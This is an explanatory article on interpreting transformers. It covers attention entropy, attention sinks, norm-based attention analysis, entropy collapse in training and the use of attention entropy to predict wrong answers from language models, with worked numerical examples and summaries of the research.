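# Attention entropy, attention rollout and the logit lens as explanations of transformer behaviour

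## What a transformer computes and what an explanation of it should do

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (for text, words or fragments of words) and repeatedly mixes information between their positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed the design for machine translation, and it is now the basis of ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Training sets the numbers inside such a model, so reading its code doesn't show why it produced one answer rather than another. Attention entropy, attention rollout and the logit lens each give a partial explanation, using numbers the model computes in one ordinary run. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input. Rollout combines attention across layers to trace information back to the input tokens. The logit lens turns the model's intermediate states into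 predictions of the next token.

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they suggested that attention could also make models more interpretable, and they printed attention maps that seemed to follow the structure of sentences. A recent mathematical monograph, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), still lists "some interpretability" among attention's advantages. Researchers disagree about how much interpretability it provides, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the numbers in those maps are.

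### One prompt from start to finish

The prompt "The capital of France is" might split into five tokens, one per word. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. BERT, a language model Google researchers released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and, in its smaller version, $d = 768$. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the original transformer adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

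The five resulting vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Let $x_i^l$ be the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Every layer makes two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

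$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

The first adds the outputs of the layer's $H$ attention heads. The second adds the output of a feed-forward network.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. For each position a head multiplies the stream by three trained matrices and gets three shorter vectors of $d_h$ numbers: a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value vector $v_i = x_i W_V$. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* glosses the query as the information a position seeks, the key as the information it offers, and the value as the information that actually travels. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every available position $j$ and converts the scores into attention weights:

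$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{Attn}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The softmax on the left turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The matrix $W_O$ on the right brings the result back to the full width of the stream.

For an example with invented numbers, let $d_h = 4$, and let the query at "is" have dot products of 2, 3, 0, 5 and 1 with the keys of "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 1, 1.5, 0, 2.5 and 0.5. The exponentials of these are 2.72, 4.48, 1, 12.18 and 1.65, which sum to 22.03, so the attention weights are 0.12, 0.20, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.07 (they sum to 0.99 because of rounding). "France" gets more than half of the attention. Suppose the first two coordinates of the value vector are (1, 0) for "capital", (0, 2) for "France" and (0, 0) for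 the rest. The weighted sum in those coordinates is (0.20, 1.11). The head multiplies the full weighted sum by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at "is".

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ makes the attention weights less concentrated. Without it, the weight on "France" in the example would be 0.83. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where the gradients used in training almost vanish.

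Elhage and colleagues infer from the formula that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it takes and how that enters the stream. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore add entirely different vectors, which matters for every method built on attention maps.

The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the smaller BERT, the intermediate vector has 3,072 numbers, four times the width of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and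 retrieve facts. For the example prompt, heads might combine information from "capital" and "France" at the last position, and feed-forward layers might supply the link to Paris. Among newer models, Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its feed-forward layers into many "experts". Both keep attention weights and a residual stream, so the three methods can still be applied.

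Transformers also normalise their vectors to keep training stable. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a trained scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction. The original transformer and BERT normalise the stream itself after every addition, while modern models normalise a copy as it enters each block and leave the stream itself unchanged. Much of the interpretability literature assumes that the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, which is literally true only in the modern layout.

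After the last layer, a modern model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix that gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x_n^L)\, W_U\big),$$

where $n$ is the last position and $L$ the last layer. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "London" and "the", with logits of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The unembedding has a further use. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The seventeenth coordinate of the stream thus has no meaning by itself. Reading the stream requires some set of directions to compare it with, and the unembedding supplies one with a word attached to each direction.

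### Encoders, decoders and the CLS token

Which positions are available to a head depends on the kind of model. A decoder, which generates text, has a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. In the example, the vector at "France" can draw on "The", "capital" and "of" but not on "is". The first token can draw only on itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the text.

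An encoder has no such mask, so each position can give weight to tokens on both sides. BERT is the standard example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller version of the model the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that the two could be compared, and the architectures are nearly identical apart from the masking. A model with access to both sides could simply copy the next word, so they trained BERT on a different task. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the words around them.

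BERT also places a token called CLS (for "classification") at the start of every input. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer adds a small output layer that reads only the final vector at CLS, then trains the whole model further on labelled reviews. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before that further training. Even afterwards, it can lose useful information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites work by Behrendt and colleagues that found such information in other tokens and intermediate layers. Because the output of a BERT classifier depends on the final CLS vector, attention-based explanations usually start from the CLS row of the attention matrix. In a decoder, the corresponding row belongs to the last token.

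### What each method reads

A decoder with the dimensions of BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads. One run over the five-token prompt produces 144 five-by-five attention matrices. It also produces a vector of 768 numbers for each position after each layer.

Attention entropy summarises one row of one attention matrix, such as the weights 0.12, 0.20, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.07 above, as a single number. Attention rollout combines all 144 matrices into one table of input tokens against output positions. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at one position after one layer, skipping the remaining layers. It uses none of the attention matrices.

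Attention entropy and attention rollout, in their basic forms, do not use value vectors, output matrices or feed-forward layers. A logit-lens reading reflects all of these, because everything they produce goes into the residual stream, but it does not show which token the information came from.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

"Why did the model output 'Paris'?" can mean at least three things. The first is which inputs mattered, and the answer might be "mostly the word 'France'". The second is what information is present at a given layer. For example, "Paris" may already be the top-ranked word after layer 9. The third is what inside the model caused the output. An answer might be that replacing a particular head's output with its output on a prompt about Italy changes the model's answer to "Rome". Ferrando and colleagues divide the field similarly, into methods that locate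 the inputs or components behind a prediction and methods that decode what internal states contain.

Evidence that answers one question about a model can be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, the stream at the last position may well encode that the text is in English and that its subject is singular. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal states, could recover both with high accuracy, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the information for its prediction. Similarly, knowing which inputs mattered doesn't show how the model used them. Barez and colleagues place the available methods on a scale from correlational to causal, and reserve causal claims for studies that change something inside the model and observe the result. By that standard, entropy, rollout and the logit lens are all at the correlational end, because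 they record what the model computed on one run without changing anything.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An answer to any of these questions can be wrong and still look right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heat map that highlights "France" is plausible whatever the model did, because readers expect that word to matter. If the model had memorised the whole sentence, a faithful map might look quite different.

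In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning that never took place. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade whether or not the model was correct. This may be too strict a rule for designing explanations, because one that nobody can follow is no use either. It is still sound as a rule for evidence, since a map's sensible appearance is no reason to believe it.

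People also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do this, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though all the highlights are unfaithful.

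Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some detail, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and set of inputs. Heat maps also assume that each token contributes independently of the others. The example prompt fits this assumption poorly, because neither "capital" nor "France" identifies Paris without the other.

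### Four measures for testing an explanation

Tests of faithfulness mostly compare an explanation with some other measurement of the model. The most direct is ablation, in which the researcher removes or blanks a token, a head or a direction in the stream and records how the output changes. If deleting "France" cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.84 to 0.40, the token's score is 0.44. For a head, the researcher can replace its output with zeros or with its average over many other inputs. Ablating either a token or a head can create conditions that the model would not normally encounter. "The capital of is", for example, is an unusual sentence, and the change in output may result as much from the odd wording as from the missing word. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because another token may carry the same information as the deleted one.

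An input gradient is the derivative of the output, such as the logit of "Paris", with respect to a token's embedding. It measures how sensitive the output is to very small changes in that embedding, and its length usually serves as the token's score. If a change of size 0.01 in the most effective direction raises the logit by 0.03, the length is 3. Gradients take little compute, but they can be close to zero for a word that matters a great deal if the model's confidence is already so high that small changes make no difference.

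Rank correlation compares two sets of scores by their order alone. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used a version called Kendall's $\tau$ to compare attention weights with gradients and with the effects of deleting words. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs of tokens that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no correspondence and −1 means complete reversal. In the example, attention ranks the first four tokens "France", "capital", "The", "of". If deletion ranks them "France", "capital", "of", "The", five of the six pairs agree, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. The lists agree on the important words, "France" and "capital", but swapping the two unimportant ones lowers $\tau$ by a third. In long texts, where most words are unimportant, such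 swaps can lower $\tau$ a lot.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Let $P$ be the original prediction of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for "Paris", "London" and "the", and let $Q$ be 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the prediction after "France" is deleted. The divergence is then about 0.42. Unlike the drop in the probability of "Paris", it depends on the whole distribution, so it also reflects changes that affect only the probabilities of the other words. The order of the distributions matters, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ here gives roughly 0.5. Jain and Wallace therefore compare attention distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the KL divergence of each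 distribution from the midpoint between them.

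## Attention entropy: how it is computed and what it has shown

Attention entropy, the measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, is the Shannon entropy of one row of attention weights. For the row belonging to position $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij},$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum.

A row of four weights, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), has an entropy of 0.94. The large weight contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 and each small one contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural; in base 2 the same row has 1.36 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens share it equally. For four tokens the maximum is 1.39 nats, and dividing 0.94 by it gives a normalised entropy of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponential of the entropy, $e^{0.94} \approx 2.6$, is the effective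 number of tokens. The head spreads its attention about as widely as one that divides it evenly among 2.6 tokens. The row for "is" in "The capital of France is", with 0.55 on "France", has an entropy of 1.24 nats, or about 3.5 effective tokens out of five.

A common variant is the Rényi entropy of order 2, $H_2 = -\ln \sum_j a_{ij}^2$. The squares of the four weights sum to 0.52, so $H_2$ is 0.65 nats, or 1.9 effective tokens. Squaring makes small weights much smaller, so $H_2$ mostly reflects the largest weights in the row. Its difference from Shannon entropy grows with the length of the text. If a head gives half its attention to one token and spreads the other half evenly over 100 more, it has 20 effective tokens by Shannon entropy and about 4 by Rényi entropy. If it spreads the second half over 10,000 tokens instead, the Shannon figure rises to 200 while the Rényi figure stays at about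 4.

### Choices that change the number

Attention entropy is usually higher in longer texts, even when a head's main target keeps the same share of attention. In the example just given, Shannon entropy rises from 3.0 to 5.3 nats. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026). This correction is exact only when attention is evenly spread. In the example it overcorrects slightly, and the normalised value falls from 0.65 to 0.58.

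In a decoder, the causal mask creates the same problem within a single text. Entropy can reach at most 0.69 nats at position 2 and 6.91 at position 1,000. A head that spreads its attention as evenly as the mask allows averages only 0.96 nats over the five positions of the France prompt, compared with 1.61 in an encoder. Comparing these raw averages would wrongly suggest that the decoder's head is more selective. Dividing each row's entropy by its maximum solves this at every position except the first, where both are zero.

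Most published figures are averages over positions, heads and inputs, and the result depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. If one head has the weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), both their entropies and the average are 0. Averaging the weights first gives (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two tokens. Li and colleagues average the heads of a layer first, so a high value in their work can mean either that every head attends broadly or that several heads attend narrowly to different tokens. Averaging the entropies avoids this ambiguity but still loses information. An average of 0.69 over four-token rows could come from rows that are all near 0.69 or from an even mix of rows at 0 and 1.39.

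Entropy also depends on whether special tokens are included. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the CLS token and 0.05 to each of two words, its entropy is 0.39 nats, about a third of the maximum. If the researcher drops CLS and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the row becomes (0.5, 0.5) and its normalised entropy is 1. Many heads give most of their attention to one such token, called an attention sink, so including or dropping it can determine whether a head counts as focused or broad.

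### Broad and focused heads in BERT and in translation

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first studies to measure attention entropy across a whole transformer. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens and calculated the average entropy of each of its 144 heads. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, were very broad and typically gave no single word more than 10 per cent of their attention. An attention row with no weight above 0.1 must have an entropy of at least $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. Such a head adds something close to a plain average of the sentence's value vectors, which Clark and colleagues call a "bag-of-vectors" representation. Among the narrower heads, four gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five did the same for the next token.

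Clark and colleagues also measured entropy from the CLS position alone. In most layers it was close to the average for all positions, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They connect this to one of BERT's training tasks, which was to judge from the final CLS vector whether the second of two passages followed the first. A summary of the whole input would be useful for that task. The explanation is sensible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to narrow the attention from CLS and check whether the model got worse at the task.

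An older translation study had already given a reason not to treat broad attention as a defect. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) trained German-to-English systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs. The systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, rather than transformers, but they had an attention layer that weighted the German words before producing each English one. Ghader and Monz compared those weights with 508 sentences in which people had marked which German words corresponded to each English word, and computed the entropy of the attention for each part of speech.

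Nouns had some of the lowest entropies, and 68 per cent of the attention for a noun went to the German words that the annotators had linked to it. Verbs had higher entropy and a share of 49 per cent, although the annotators had linked almost as few words to each verb (1.2 on average) as to each noun (1.1). The rest of the attention for verbs went to words and symbols that included adverbs, punctuation, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. The system still predicted verbs better than nouns, and for verbs, entropy correlated little with prediction error.

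Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb correctly requires attention to other parts of the sentence. This makes linguistic sense, because the form of an English verb depends on its subject and auxiliaries. However, the system also had access to the English words it had already produced, and verbs may be easier to guess from those. The study does establish that wide attention and good predictions can occur together.

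### Concentration and distance in vision transformers

Entropy does not depend on where the attended tokens are, so shuffling the weights in a row leaves it unchanged. This is easier to notice with images than with text, because distance on an image has a plain meaning. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) measured each head's normalised entropy and its mean attention distance, which is the average distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention and divided by the length of the grid's diagonal.

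On their 8 × 8 grid, a patch in one corner that attends only to the opposite corner has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 1. A patch in the middle that attends equally to itself and its eight neighbours has a normalised entropy of 0.53 and a distance of 0.11. The corner patch's attention is more concentrated but less local, so neither measure can replace the other.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small model with eight layers of eight heads on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With basic training, no head had a normalised entropy below 0.551 or a distance below 0.316. They then added common techniques: automatic distortions of the images, softened labels, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. One head in the first layer now had an entropy of 0.047 and a distance of 0.008, so it attended almost entirely to a patch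 and its immediate surroundings.

Training with every combination of the three techniques showed that CutMix was responsible. The most local head had a distance of 0.024 or less in every version trained with CutMix, and 0.210 or more in every version trained without it. The proposed explanation is that CutMix often hides part of the object, so the model has to learn to recognise objects from small regions.

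CutMix alone raised accuracy from 48.5 to 55.1 per cent, and the automatic distortions alone raised it to 55.2. The lowest head entropy was 0.096 in the first model and 0.763 in the second, so two models can be almost equally accurate even when only one has sharply focused heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each version only once, on a model of 2.4 million parameters, so the exact values may not carry over to other runs or larger models. I would be surprised, though, if chance explained the wide gap between the versions with and without CutMix.

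### Entropy collapse during training

Attention entropy can also signal unstable training. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) tracked it in models for images, speech, translation and text, averaging over positions, heads and examples. When training became unstable, with the error oscillating or growing without limit, entropy usually fell sharply at the same time, which the paper calls entropy collapse. For example, doubling the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer sent its attention entropy to nearly zero, and training failed.

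Part of the explanation is mathematical. The softmax can concentrate attention only as far as the scores allow, and large query and key matrices allow large scores. For $T$ tokens, Zhai and colleagues prove that

$$H_i \geq \ln\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}},$$

where $\sigma$ combines the size of the query and key matrices with the size of the input vectors. With 100 tokens, the lowest possible entropy is 2.48 nats at $\sigma = 5$ and 0.05 nats at $\sigma = 10$. Doubling $\sigma$ thus removes nearly all of the guaranteed spread, which is why a collapse can happen quickly once the weights start to grow.

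That leaves open whether low entropy causes the instability or merely accompanies it. Zhai and colleagues tested this by forcing a collapse in a vision transformer that was training normally. They suddenly cut the temperature, the number that divides all the attention scores, from 1 to 0.1. The same cut in the France example would raise the weight on "France" from 0.55 to 0.99995 and lower the entropy from 1.24 nats to 0.0005. When they made the cut at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value, the first layer's entropy fell sharply and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed model. Raising the temperature to 100 hurt performance but did not destabilise training, so a sudden change in temperature was not enough by itself to cause the instability.

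*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* proposes σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $\frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}W$, where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is a single trained number. Training can then adjust the matrix's size smoothly. In tests of an image classifier with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup, seven failed without σReparam and all eight succeeded with it, with an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent, even without layer normalisation. In translation, σReparam prevented all three runs of a model with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers from failing, but none of the three runs with 100 of each.

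The success of σReparam is limited evidence that entropy collapse causes instability. σReparam changes every linear layer, including the feed-forward layers, so it may stabilise training in some other way and prevent the collapse as a side effect. The temperature experiment is better evidence because it acts on attention directly. It shows that a forced collapse can destabilise a model early in training, but a collapse that occurs in ordinary training may still be a symptom of something else. Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the relationship is causal.

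A further reason for doubt is that Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, found models that trained normally with attention entropy of almost zero. In these models, each position attended almost entirely to itself. In models that crashed, the entropy was just as low, but the attention matrix also had low rank, meaning that its rows were nearly copies or combinations of a few patterns. In the simplest low-rank case, every position attends only to the first token and so receives the same vector. The entropy is then exactly 0, as it also is when each position attends only to itself and the positions stay distinct.

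Qi and colleagues trace the crashes to the product of the query and key matrices, which comes to act strongly in only a few directions. Their remedy limits the learning rate when an update is large relative to the existing weights. They disagree with the earlier work by Zhai and colleagues, which describes attention matrices as keeping a high rank during entropy collapse. Perhaps the two groups observed different kinds of failure. Someone monitoring a training run would do well to check both the rank and the entropy of the attention matrices.

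### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Several groups in 2026 tried to use attention entropy to detect wrong answers from language models. The most developed attempt is HeadEntropy, by Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. They start from the idea that training settles the attention patterns behind facts a model has learned well, so that further training would hardly change them. How easily a row of weights changes depends on its spread. If its scores shift slightly, each weight responds to its own score in proportion to $a_j(1 - a_j)$, and these terms add up to

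$$\sum_j a_j(1-a_j) = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2}.$$

The result is 0.48 for the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 0 for a row with all its weight on one token. HeadEntropy averages this quantity over tokens and heads. Ostmeier and colleagues predicted that higher values would go with wrong answers.

To check the idea, they followed a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, through five stages of its training, using 1,000 trivia questions. On the questions where the model had improved most between two stages, the measure fell consistently but only slightly further than on the rest. The pooled figure was −0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also acknowledge that the formula is incomplete, because it measures only how sensitive a head is to a change in its scores, while the actual change in training also depends on the size of the gradient that reaches the head.

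The main test covered five models and five sets of questions on trivia, medicine, mathematics and fact-checking. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HeadEntropy averaged 0.736 without any training on labelled answers. The best alternative that also needed no training, another attention statistic called the attention score, averaged 0.685. Asking the model how certain it was gave 0.655, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities gave 0.646. The averages conceal large differences between models:

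| Model | HeadEntropy | Attention score | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.723 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy was barely better than chance, while ordinary next-token entropy worked fairly well. Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave open why HeadEntropy did poorly on it. Response length is one possible explanation worth checking, because a model may reason for longer on questions it finds hard, and longer texts tend to have higher entropy whatever the model knows. HeadEntropy does not correct for length, and response length alone was not among the nine methods it was compared with.

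Llama's attention still carries information about correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives each head its own coefficient, and it reached 0.879 for Llama on trivia questions. Probably some of Llama's heads spread their attention more on wrong answers and others spread it less, so a plain average cancels much of the signal. Across all the models, the classifier averaged 0.867 when trained and tested on the same kind of question, level with a classifier that used the model's final-layer vectors. On a new kind of question, it fell to about 0.74, no better than the plain average, which needs no training.

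Other work from the same year suggests that a general rule is unlikely. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found clear differences in entropy between true and invented answers in most heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but almost none in most heads of Phi-4. Neither Phi-4 nor Qwen3-32B showed diffuse attention, even when giving invented answers. These findings are hard to reconcile with HeadEntropy's results, which were good on Qwen3-32B and poor on Llama.

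Even the direction of the effect is disputed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) used KL divergence to measure how far attention departs from an even spread. For a row of $n$ weights this equals $\ln n - H$, so it is large when entropy is low. Wrong answers had more extreme departures, so some of their attention was unusually concentrated. The two findings may be compatible, because a model's average head could become broader while a few heads became very narrow. But a user who knew only that low entropy signals a correct answer would mistake those few narrow heads for a sign that the answer was right.

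How well attention entropy works also depends on the type of question. According to *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), entropy in the first layer separated true from invented answers on one benchmark with an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941 for three models. On three other benchmarks, the best results from any of the layers examined ranged from 0.489 to 0.774. Only the first benchmark gave a passage containing the evidence before each question. When the passage supports the answer, the model has a definite place to attend to. Entropy on that benchmark may therefore indicate whether the answer appears in the text, which is useful but different from indicating whether the model learned it in training.

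### Whether low entropy means the model is certain

Attention entropy is distinct from the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which reflects how certain the model is about the next word. If "Paris", "London" and "the" have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the output entropy is 0.52 nats. People often take a sharply focused head as a sign of a confident model, but nothing in the architecture makes the two entropies rise and fall together. After "A large city in France is", a head could put all its attention on "France" while the output probabilities were split between Paris, Lyon and Marseille. After a long paragraph full of clues, the model could be certain of "Paris" even with its attention spread over all of them.

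Li and colleagues compared attention entropy with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at 97,995 tokens that a language model had produced while solving mathematics problems. The correlation was −0.19, so one quantity accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The model was, if anything, slightly more certain where its attention was broader, which is the opposite of what the common reading predicts. The common reading therefore fails this test as a general claim about attention, although some individual head might still track certainty well, since the study averaged the heads of a single middle layer before making the comparison.

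Their training experiments also suggest that attention entropy is not just another measure of uncertainty. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers, and varied which tokens in its solutions it learned from. Learning from all tokens gave an average of 34.4 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. Learning only from the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable and gave 31.7 per cent, but five of eight runs broke down when the model learned only from the fifth with the highest. Learning only from the tokens where the model was least certain of the next word gave 34.3 per cent. If attention entropy just measured uncertainty, training on the tokens with the highest attention entropy and training on the least certain ones should have had similar effects.

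Li and colleagues got their best results by keeping every token and changing its influence over time. Emphasising low-entropy tokens first and high-entropy tokens later raised the average score to 37.2 per cent, which they attribute to building a stable base before adding the more volatile tokens. The reverse order averaged only slightly less, at 36.9 per cent, but on the hardest of the four benchmarks it scored 3.8 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for low-entropy tokens first.

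Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens a head attends to. The rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have the same entropy, even if the main weight falls on "France" in one and on a comma in the other. Entropy doesn't measure the head's effect on the output either. If the attended tokens all had the same value vector, the head's output would be the same whatever the weights, so entropy could go from zero to its maximum without changing the prediction. Some heads may not matter much whatever their entropy. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites studies in which models lost most of their heads without catastrophic damage. Clark and colleagues found many heads in BERT that concentrated on the separator token between passages, and gradients suggested that giving this token more or less attention would hardly have changed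 the output.

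## Attention sinks, value vectors and what attention weights leave out

A token's contribution to a head depends on its attention weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. Since $W_O$ is an ordinary matrix, one can apply it to each value vector before adding them up instead of afterwards. The head's output is then

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O,$$

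where $b_V$ is a constant that BERT and some other models add to every value vector. Say a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose transformed vector $f(x_j)$ has length 0.05, and 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths of 0.045 and 0.2, so the token with a tenth of the attention adds more than four times as much as the other.

### Measuring the weighted vector

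Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length (norm) of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the attention weight $a_{ij}$ alone. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used to study its attention. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean, but in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

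Measuring the length of weighted vectors instead of attention weights made the most difference for separator tokens, on which many of BERT's heads concentrate. These tokens had large weights, but their weighted vectors were mostly short. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector before weighting was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the two factors largely cancelled. Clark and colleagues had guessed that attending to the separator was a "no-op", a way for a head to add nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. The short weighted vectors support that guess. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that attention weights alone did not show.

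Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector (the largest norm). They then compared the matches with human annotations, using an error rate on which 0 is perfect. In the best layer, the error was 47.7 per cent with weights and 41.4 with norms. These matches used the English word the model was about to produce. When the researchers used the word it had just taken in instead, the error was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms, so changing the English word helped more than switching from weights to norms. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

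### How attention sinks came to light

BERT's separator token is an early example of an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to reduce memory use. A decoder stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Keeping only the most recent keys and values limits this growth, but models broke down as soon as those of the first few tokens were discarded.

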